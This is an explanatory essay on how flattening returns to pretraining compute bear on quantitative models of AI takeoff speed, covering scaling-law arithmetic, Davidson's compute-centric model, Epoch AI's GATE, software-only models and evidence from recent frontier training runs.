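# What diminishing returns to pretraining imply for models of AI takeoff speed

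## Pretraining, effective compute and takeoff speed

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing part of human cognitive work to doing all of it, and then surpasses the people who did it. Researchers estimate the length of this period with quantitative models that draw on machine learning and the economics of growth. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) estimated a median of about three years between AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

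Many models of AI takeoff speed date from a time when developers improved AI systems mainly by training bigger ones, and each tenfold increase in training compute brought a large and fairly predictable gain. If that gain is shrinking, the models' estimates need to be re-examined.

### How developers build a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (its weights) that determine the strength of the connections between simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Developers first collect and clean examples, most of them from the internet. Then comes pretraining, the first and usually the largest training stage, in which the network learns to predict billions or trillions of pieces of mostly human-made text, images and other data. With text, it predicts the next word or fragment of a word. When a prediction is wrong,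 the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error on similar predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, a pretraining run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad general knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

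Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Human raters can judge each attempt. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do this by checking the answer or running the code, so nobody has to write out the solution beforehand. This becomes important once human-made data runs short.

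Inference is the use of the finished model. Each question a user asks requires new computation, and developers can get better answers by using more of it, a practice known as inference scaling. A "reasoning" system writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Another method is to generate many answers and pick the best. Davidson cites an early OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them raised performance as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

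The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training. The report offers this as a judgement, without figures for each stage's share, and notes that developers disclose little about how they build their most advanced systems.

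### Compute, software efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research institute Epoch AI, uses as its benchmark Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs roughly $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10²² over a year. Large clusters cost more per operation because they also need cooling, power and fast connections between chips.

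Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is the capability that a given amount of physical compute produces. Better algorithms and data raise software efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A few years later, it spends four times as much on its largest run and buys chips that do two and a half times as much arithmetic per dollar, so the new run uses 10²⁷ FLOP. If better algorithms also let each operation achieve what ten used to, the new run's effective compute is 10²⁸ FLOP, measured against the original algorithms. The budget has risen fourfold and effective compute a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the unit that most of this literature uses.

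The software part of that growth is large. The studies *GATE* relies on find that the raw compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months.

Diminishing returns to pretraining concern the relation between effective compute, which is an input, and the capability gained from each further tenfold increase in it. Even in the best years of scaling, progress came from multiplying compute, so the same absolute addition produced less and less improvement as training runs grew. The flattening discussed here is stronger, because each tenfold increase in pretraining compute produces a smaller gain than the one before it.

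Effective compute treats a doubling from better algorithms as equivalent to a doubling from more chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores that an improvement may work better at some scales than at others. Neither *GATE* nor Davidson's model includes the supply of data as a separate input, so in both models a developer who has run out of new human-written text is no worse off than one with plenty.

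A developer pays for training once and can then copy the weights as often as it likes, but it pays for inference on every task. Within limits, it can trade one for the other. In *GATE*, ten to a hundred times more inference compute can substitute for a training run ten times larger. Most individual techniques can shift the balance only by a factor of ten to a hundred, so a model cannot do a task too far beyond its trained ability, however long it runs. A developer can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a smaller model on a large model's outputs. Pretraining can therefore lower running costs even where it adds little at the frontier of capability.

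### What takeoff speed measures

Davidson measures takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does, so the term covers some of a plumber's work and all of an accountant's. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the switch and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it. To automate a task, AI must be good enough at it, and there must be enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires.

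Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might bring AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. At 20%, he estimates that AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since output is around $100 trillion, about half of it goes to labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. Other writers use different endpoints. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to AI far above that level, a later stage that Davidson expects to take less than a year.

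People who argue about takeoff often treat three questions as one: when it starts, how long it lasts, and whether progress during it is smooth or comes in jumps. Takeoff would be late, short and smooth if AI reached the 20% mark in 2035 and climbed steadily to 100% by 2037. It would be early, long and jumpy if AI reached 20% in 2028, stalled for a decade, and then jumped to 100% after a single discovery.

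The date of full automation and the length of takeoff influence one another. In Davidson's simulations, the median date of full automation is 2043, with a takeoff of 2.9 years. When he lowered the median compute requirement for full automation by five orders of magnitude, the date moved up to about 2034 and takeoff shrank to 1.7 years, because an easier target is reached sooner and takes less time to approach. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed and the 20% mark becomes easier to reach, takeoff gets longer but full automation still arrives sooner, since partly capable systems have more time to speed up the research.

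Davidson defines a substantial discontinuity as a single jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and he tentatively put the probability of one around the human range at about 6%. His simulations contain no jumps, but steady growth was steep enough that in a tenth of the runs that reached full automation this century, automation rose from 20% to 100% in under ten months.

Writers have used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, which confuses speed with smoothness. The LessWrong post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a jumpy one, because AI would contribute to its own development throughout, not only at the end. The argument is informal, but Davidson's model gives a similar result when the compute requirement for full automation stays fixed.

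Growth in capability is different from growth in economic impact. Davidson's milestones concern what AI could readily do, and firms may take far longer to put it to use because of regulation, caution and the need to reorganise work. He expects impact to trail capability for the most part, though competition may shorten the delays in strategically important fields, and AI well above human level might remove them. He also expects little lag inside AI research itself, where there are no customers to reassure and fewer rules to satisfy. This exception matters because AI research is the one sector in which early use directly increases capability.

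### Three families of model

Compute-centric models assume that some amount of compute would have been enough to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms, and that better software reduces that amount. Davidson's is the main example. He estimates how much effective compute must rise between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them, then simulates how fast the largest training run will grow to find roughly how long that rise takes. Growth speeds up along the way because AI accelerates research on both chips and algorithms as it automates more tasks. These models use evidence from pretraining to estimate how much the share of tasks AI can perform rises with training compute. Part of Davidson's evidence for that rate was the improvement between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), whose training run was about 300 times larger. If later scale-ups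 improved models less than that one did, the rate he inferred from it is too high.

Economic growth models place AI within a model of the whole economy. In *GATE*, investment buys effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Automation then raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in chips and research. The model solves for the path of spending that gives the representative household the most consumption over time. It depends on pretraining partly because it assumes that more compute automates more tasks, which Epoch AI justifies by the scaling laws that predict a model's performance from its training compute. Pretraining also provides the motive to invest, since investors fund larger training runs because they automate more work. In an optional extension, investors are unsure how compute translates into automation and revise their beliefs as results come in, so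 disappointing training runs can reduce later spending. Growth models overlap with the compute-centric family, since Davidson's model includes a growth model and *GATE* includes a compute-based account of AI.

Researchers use software-only models, which hold hardware roughly fixed, to study whether AI could accelerate progress just by improving AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons for focusing on software: AI systems are improving quickly at AI research, and a developer can use a better system to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. In these models, AI systems that can do research form a workforce that produces better systems, which then enlarge the workforce. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research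 effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the simplest versions, with research fully automated, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Chan and colleagues list several factors that could limit this feedback: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs take time.

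Pretraining matters to this family of models even though they hold hardware fixed, because existing estimates of r measure software progress by training efficiency, the reduction in compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Chan and colleagues point out that most of these estimates neglect gains outside pretraining. The estimates also come from years in which compute was growing fast. Some algorithmic improvements help only at large scale, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger training runs. In that case, r would be lower once compute grows slowly, but counting the neglected gains from post-training could push it up.

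The conversion from efficiency to labour has another weak point. When researchers cut the compute needed to run a model, the same chips support proportionally more automated researchers. Cutting the compute needed to train a model gives better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this gain is equivalent to a proportional increase in number, but call the assumption potentially questionable. It becomes more questionable if a given increase in effective training compute improves models less than it used to.

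If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute yields less capability than it used to, the change would affect different parts of the three families of models, and its effects might not all point the same way. It could widen the gap that takeoff has to cover and discourage the investment needed to close it. It could also push developers towards RL and inference, where spending works differently and the older conversion rates between compute and capability may not apply.

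## How far the returns to pretraining have flattened

### The arithmetic of scaling laws

Researchers judge a pretraining run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss for a test set, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens. At a loss of 0.99 the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and at 0.76 about 47%.

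In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls as a power law of training compute, with an exponent of about −0.05 for the web text they used. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67 after one tenfold increase, 2.38 after two and 2.12 after three, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before. Halving the loss takes about a million times more compute.

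In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that model size and data should both grow with the square root of compute. Their formula for the loss also includes a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Extra compute shrinks only the part of the loss above the floor. With their exponents, a tenfold increase in compute removes roughly 30% of that part. If the loss is 2.00 and the floor is 1.70, the next tenfold increase brings the loss to 1.91, and the one after that to 1.85.

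Under either formula, each tenfold increase in compute has always reduced the loss by less than the one before. Scaling was still worthwhile because small reductions in loss came with large gains in what the models could do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicts that as the loss nears its floor, apparent progress will slow while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. He does not know where the floor is. If he is right, a flattening loss curve is poor evidence that capability is flattening.

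Few recent figures show how loss changes with training compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company that builds coding models, gives the loss of four models on three kinds of text kept out of training. Each model used about ten times the training compute of the last. Loss is measured in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

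| Training compute (FLOP) | Private code | Research papers | Maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| about 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| about 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| about 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

On all three, the last step brought less than half the gain of the step before. On code, the loss fell by 10%, then 9%, then 4%. Magic's cost estimates rise only eightfold over the last step, from about $0.5 million to $4 million, which might account for a little of the shortfall. These four runs show that the gain can shrink faster than the 2020 formula predicts, but they all come from one company and are far smaller than the largest runs at the big laboratories, so they cannot show what happens at the frontier.

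### Three things that can stall

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, thinks people who argue about whether pretraining has stalled are often discussing different things. He separates the scaling laws, how fast developers increase pretraining compute, and the practical value of each tenfold increase. These are separate inputs to a takeoff model.

The scaling laws support the assumption that more effective compute keeps producing better models. If they broke down, there might be no amount of compute sufficient for full automation. Ord thinks the laws may well hold, and would not be surprised if the curve had no kink.

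The growth of training compute determines how fast developers get from partial to full automation. Ord does see a slowdown in this growth, estimating that training compute for frontier models rose more than tenfold a year in the earlier period and has risen less than threefold a year since.

If each tenfold increase has less practical value, AI needs more of them to get from 20% of tasks to 100%, which widens the effective-compute gap. Ord thinks this value has also fallen, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had only material such as Reddit comments left to add. Overall, he estimates that pretraining contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

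Takeoff could take longer because effective compute grows more slowly or because each increase in it is worth less. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Takeoff then lasts four years, ignoring any help from AI in the research. If growth drops to about threefold a year, which is half an order of magnitude, takeoff lasts eight years. It also lasts eight years if growth stays at tenfold but each tenfold increase is worth half as much, because the gap is then eight orders of magnitude. New data centres could reverse a slowdown in growth, but they would not restore the value of each tenfold increase.

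Ord's estimate covers only progress from adding chips. He credits gains from better pretraining algorithms to the researchers who invent them, whereas takeoff models multiply the gains from chips and algorithms together to get effective compute. Halving his figure therefore does not halve the growth of effective compute.

### Disappointing runs, 2024 and 2025

The first signs of flattening returns came from the press. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters in late 2024 that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Leaks described the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Outsiders could not check these accounts, which concerned unreleased models, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that some observers disagreed.

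Researchers who expected pretraining to end mostly cited a shortage of data. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models train on roughly 15 trillion. By Hoffmann's square-root rule, twenty times more data could support a run with 400 times the compute. The total quantity of text therefore cannot explain disappointments in 2024, though a shortage of good text could.

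GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, gave the public its first chance to judge a larger model. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the work over several clusters of chips because no single one was big enough. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input and 10 times as much for output as for its existing model, GPT-4o. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter Transformer that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. A few months after the launch, OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

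In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short of the gains expected from its scale. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Algorithms had little time to improve between releases, so differences between the models should mostly reflect scale. Tmychow extrapolated from these differences to predict how much a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute should improve on GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction.

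This is decent evidence that scaling still worked, but the comparison makes GPT-4.5's gains look better than they were. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and at the rates of software progress that *GATE* relies on, better algorithms should have multiplied effective compute by another three to six times. A model that only matches the prediction from physical compute has therefore improved less than its effective compute would suggest.

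Each earlier whole-numbered GPT generation had used around 100 times more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to new RL methods for reasoning, which appeared around September 2024 and made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Most developers had been using about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so tripling post-training compute added far less to the total.

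In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind. Under those conditions, a developer would move money out of pretraining even if pretraining worked as well as ever. The estimate also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including experiments, in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so the company was not cutting its research compute spending overall.

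*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post from before GPT-5's release, argues that people who came to expect human-level AI soon because pretraining kept beating expectations should move their forecasts part of the way back if they believe it no longer does. One commenter objected that pretraining only has to scale until a base model plus RL can automate machine-learning research, and that each generation brings that point closer.

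### Whether anyone had bought the next scale-up

Another reading of the same events is that the decisive test, a much larger pretraining run, had not yet happened. In You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend, would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. That would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while customers and experimenters competed for the rest. You's forecast was that no new pretraining run of that size would happen until 2027.

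In a reply to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the largest training systems grew from about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2022 to 10²⁰ in 2024, and he projected 10²¹ in 2026 and 1.2 × 10²² in 2028, or about twice that by 2030. That is a 1,700- to 3,500-fold increase in total, and GPT-4.5 is only about a third of the way along it on a logarithmic scale. Users also compared GPT-4.5 with newer rivals, some of which were plausibly trained with about a third as much compute, and OpenAI had not given it the RL training that makes a reasoning model. Nesov doubted that anyone could judge the effect of the remaining 120-fold increase from a threefold one.

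The hardware constraint explains the absence of a 10²⁷ FLOP run well. It also explains part of the slump in compute growth, without assuming that scale has become less valuable. It suggests that the earlier pace could not have continued, since making models a hundred times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic.

The argument works less well for developers who spent heavily. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors. Epoch AI observes something similar about Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" its way forward, while other labs put more effort into algorithms. If he is right, scale still had value but was no longer enough to produce the best model.

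### The larger models of 2026

Pretraining clearly improved again in 2026. Whether larger scale was the reason is much less clear.

The best evidence is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki disclosed the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a held-out portion of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year, and he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

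Progress between those points was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's plot as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards and a large drop in loss by GPT-6.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

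GPT-4.5 is the most informative point on the plot. Mowshowitz puts it level with GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. If so, GPT-4.5, OpenAI's big model of 2025, did predict text much better than the smaller models that replaced it, and it disappointed because this helped users so little at the time. This fits Ord's view that the scaling law can hold while the practical value of scale falls. It also fits Nesov's view, since GPT-4.5 never received the post-training that might have made its better predictions more useful.

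Ord himself worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and splitting text into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token even when the model predicts the text equally well. If uncorrected, this change could hide some of the progress between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the pattern, though he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

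The link between loss and ability is also looser than Pachocki's list of milestones suggests. He acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering this loss. Mowshowitz points out that post-training improved over the same years, so the lower loss may not have caused the mathematical breakthroughs.

OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, but does not say how much came from compute alone. When it announced *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", again without saying how much each contributed. A member of the evaluation organisation METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought that much of the recent acceleration in AI research came from getting more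 out of each unit of compute.

Outside estimates suggest a moderate increase in compute. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 GPUs in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Nesov assumed 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each of the newest chips and 40% use of their capacity, which gives roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra's run, part of which may have gone to RL. The same method gives about 3 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and a little over 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so Astra would have about three times GPT-4.5's compute and 40 times GPT-4's. That would confirm Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the 10²⁷ FLOP run would have come a year earlier than You expected.

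Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 GPUs, the size of system Nesov had projected for 2026. The larger test of scale was therefore still to come when Astra appeared.

Evidence about the other laboratories is thinner. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what its system card calls a "large increase in capabilities". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected the jump to come substantially from larger or better pretraining. He guessed at about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute. That would be roughly on the long-run trend for training compute, but no disclosure from Anthropic supports the guess. Microsoft has published one loss figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test set, which is close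 to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their loss figures. Without such figures, nobody outside Google can tell how much of Gemini 4's ability comes from pretraining.

OpenAI's plot arranges models by date, and the most important number it omits is the training compute behind each point. Raschka takes the plot as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, but he would also like to see it redrawn against FLOP. Magic's results on code suggest how much this matters. The loss fell about 16%, from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 10%, as in Magic's first step, that fall takes about 60 times more effective compute, and a run 40 times larger than GPT-4's would supply most of it. If each tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 4%, as in Magic's last step, the fall takes nearly 30,000 times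 more, and better algorithms and data must have supplied the remaining factor of about 700. The first case would mean that returns to scale were good all along, and the second that they had become very poor.

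## How the compute-centric model turns compute into automation

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model mainly tracks the effective compute of the largest training run. It makes no difference in the model whether a lab's loss falls because of more chips or better algorithms. Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform, and that share in turn affects how fast effective compute grows.

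### Two points on a curve

Davidson based his requirement for full automation on Ajeya Cotra's earlier *Bio Anchors*. It used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute would have been enough, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra's median was about 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* raises this to 10³⁶ because AI that can do every cognitive task is plausibly harder to build. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude less.

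The 10³⁶ FLOP figure means that experts in 2020 could have trained such a system with that much compute and two to five years to experiment. Nobody can run that test, and Davidson calls the amount highly uncertain. He draws it from a wide distribution in his main simulations.

The other point on the curve is the requirement for AI that can perform 20% of tasks. His best guess is 10³² FLOP, which makes the effective-compute gap four orders of magnitude. The model needs a requirement for every percentage, so he interpolates from these two points using a method he calls "pretty hacky". In the model, a shortage of chips to run the AI rarely holds automation back.

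Takeoff time is then roughly distance divided by speed. The speed is the sum of the growth rates of spending on the largest run, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency. In one of Davidson's worked examples, spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. These are continuous rates, so effective compute roughly triples each year. At that speed, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 13 years to cross.

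### Three loops

At first, people supply nearly all the growth. Davidson assumes that once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its potential, and spending on training runs, chip research and software research rises faster. He converts research spending into progress using the returns to research effort, r, which he estimates from past data at about 5 for FLOP per dollar and 1.25 for software.

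AI then starts to contribute to its own development. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation centres on three production functions, for hardware research, software research, and goods and services. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. The results of one time step determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next.

In the software loop, better software raises the effective compute of the next training run, so AI can do more research tasks. It also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI on tasks it can already do. Both effects increase research effort, which improves software again. Better chips have the same two effects, but only after factories have made them. In the investment loop, automation raises the output of the whole economy, and developers spend a share of that output on training. So if economic growth rises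 from 3% to 7%, growth in training spending rises by four percentage points.

### Why partial automation matters so much

The full report sets out a simplified equation for software research:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here, I is total research input, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Research input depends only on L when f is 0 and only on C when f is 1. In between, its growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of L and C.

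Effective compute grows much faster than the number of researchers, so AI can add substantially to the growth of research input even when it does a small share of the tasks. Davidson's rough figures are growth of 25% a year for human input after the wake-up and 100% for effective compute. If AI does a quarter of the tasks, research input grows at about 44% a year instead of 25%. If AI does half, it grows at about 63%. By around a quarter of tasks, AI contributes more of this growth than humans do, long before it can do a researcher's whole job.

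The equation leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson suspects that the real threshold is closer to 35%. The full model uses a production function in which the tasks AI cannot do limit total output. When AI automates a share x of tasks, people move to the remaining ones, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x). Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks raises the multiplier to at most the cube of that figure. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, half by between 2 and 8, and three quarters by between 4 and 64.

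A simpler calculation by Davidson shows how much automation shortens takeoff. Suppose the gap is one unit wide, and the speed of crossing it is 1 without automation and 1/x with it, where x is the distance left to cross. Crossing the last 80% of the gap takes 0.8 units of time without automation and 0.8²/2 = 0.32 with it, which is 2.5 times faster. His full simulations gave about the same speed-up.

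Partial automation also shortens the delay caused by a higher compute requirement. In the model, full automation arrives in 2038 if the requirement is 10³³ FLOP and the gap is three orders of magnitude, and in 2050 if the requirement is 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap is six. The second requirement is a million times higher but is met only 12 years later. The difference is 19 years in Cotra's framework, which leaves out the help of partly capable systems.

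### What comes out

The summary on the website of Open Philanthropy shows how the estimate changed as Davidson built up the model.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple model, human investment only | 8 |
| Full simulation, human investment only | about 12 |
| Full simulation with AI automation, best-guess inputs | about 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | about 3 |

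When people do all the work, takeoff is slower in the full simulation than in the simple model because the simulation includes more bottlenecks. Automation shortens takeoff in the simulation from 12 years to five.

The last step, from five years to three, comes from how Davidson handled uncertainty. He drew each input at random between a conservative and an aggressive value and redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This excluded combinations that paired an easy target with a wide gap. The median gap shrank to 3.3 orders of magnitude and takeoff to about four years. Including the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened takeoff by about another year.

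Among the simulations that reached full automation this century, takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in the fastest tenth and more than 12.5 years in the slowest tenth. In his own estimate, Davidson kept the three-year median but widened this range to between 0.3 and 20 years to allow for sudden jumps, slow deployment and the work of gathering data.

To find out which inputs mattered most, he moved each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute requirement for full automation mattered most, followed by the effective-compute gap. Next came the penalty for adding researchers in parallel, the returns to software research, and the relative ease of automating AI research. The strength of the bottlenecks and the extent to which longer thinking can replace training compute also mattered. Epoch AI, which coded the model and ran the simulations, describes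 this sensitivity analysis as superficial because it varies one input at a time.

Together, the top two inputs describe how capability rises with effective compute. Flatter pretraining returns call that relation into question. A low requirement shortens takeoff because it limits how wide the gap can be and because developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips when they reach the 20% mark. They can then cross much of the gap just by using a larger share for one training run.

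### Later runs and the 2030 date

Epoch AI put the model online so anyone can change the inputs. In the run given in its published description, the median date for full automation is 2045 and the median takeoff lasts 3.6 years, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in Davidson's summary. These differences are small relative to the spread within either run.

A much larger revision appeared on the forum LessWrong in early 2025. Its writer argued that "crunch time", meaning the years between society waking up to AI and full automation, might be about to begin. The writer started from the interactive model's date of about 2040 and made two changes.

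One change was to the growth rate of effective compute. The original settings implied that the effective compute of leading models grew about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data showed about twelvefold growth, from a four- to fivefold rise in physical compute and a threefold rise in algorithmic efficiency. This change alone moved the projected date of full automation to late 2034.

The other change lowered the compute required for full automation. The writer guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Keeping Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, the writer calculated a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, several thousand times below the original 10³⁶. This change alone moved the predicted date of full automation to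 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. The widely quoted date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027–28 or in 2035.

The change to the speed is based on measurements, although growth has since been a little slower than expected. In the central scenario, physical compute grows 3.25-fold a year between GPT-4 and the models of 2025, slowing to threefold a year by 2027. If Astra's training run was 40 times larger than GPT-4's, as Nesov's method suggests, growth between the two releases averaged about 2.9-fold a year.

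The change to the target is much shakier. The 2.5% is a judgement, and the writer considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. The 10²⁷ FLOP figure also relies on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose size the writer inferred from its price. Much of o1's advantage over earlier models came from RL and longer thinking, but the calculation attributes its research ability to effective compute and assumes that more effective compute would keep adding ability at the same rate. If pretraining returns have flattened, the estimated requirement for full automation could be far too low.

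The scenarios also rely on growth rates that the writer set by hand, and they include AI's help with research only in roughly the last year before full automation. So we can learn little from them about the feedback loops that distinguish Davidson's model from a simple extrapolation.

### One smooth curve

Both versions depend on the assumption that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, whatever mixture of hardware and software supplies it.

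The LessWrong writer doubted that algorithms always act as a simple multiplier on compute. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, works better than older designs at large scale and worse at small scale, so no single number describes how much compute it saves. The same difficulty would arise if good text ran short. More chips would then add little, while a better way of learning from the same text might add a lot, and a model with one measure of progress cannot represent that difference.

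Davidson's model also assumes that developers will reach full automation by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm. He acknowledges that it omits the supply of data, and suggests that a fuller model could treat data and training environments as inputs that developers increase alongside compute. Good data may be harder to expand than compute, since its quantity was not already doubling every one to three years. In a discussion of the report, Davidson called the lack of profit incentives "a significant weakness". Firms might fail to capture the value they create and be unable to raise money for runs much above about $5 billion, even after the wake-up. *GATE* later made investment depend on expected returns.

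The model includes inference only as a partial substitute for training. Adding this option moves the best-guess date of full automation about five years earlier.

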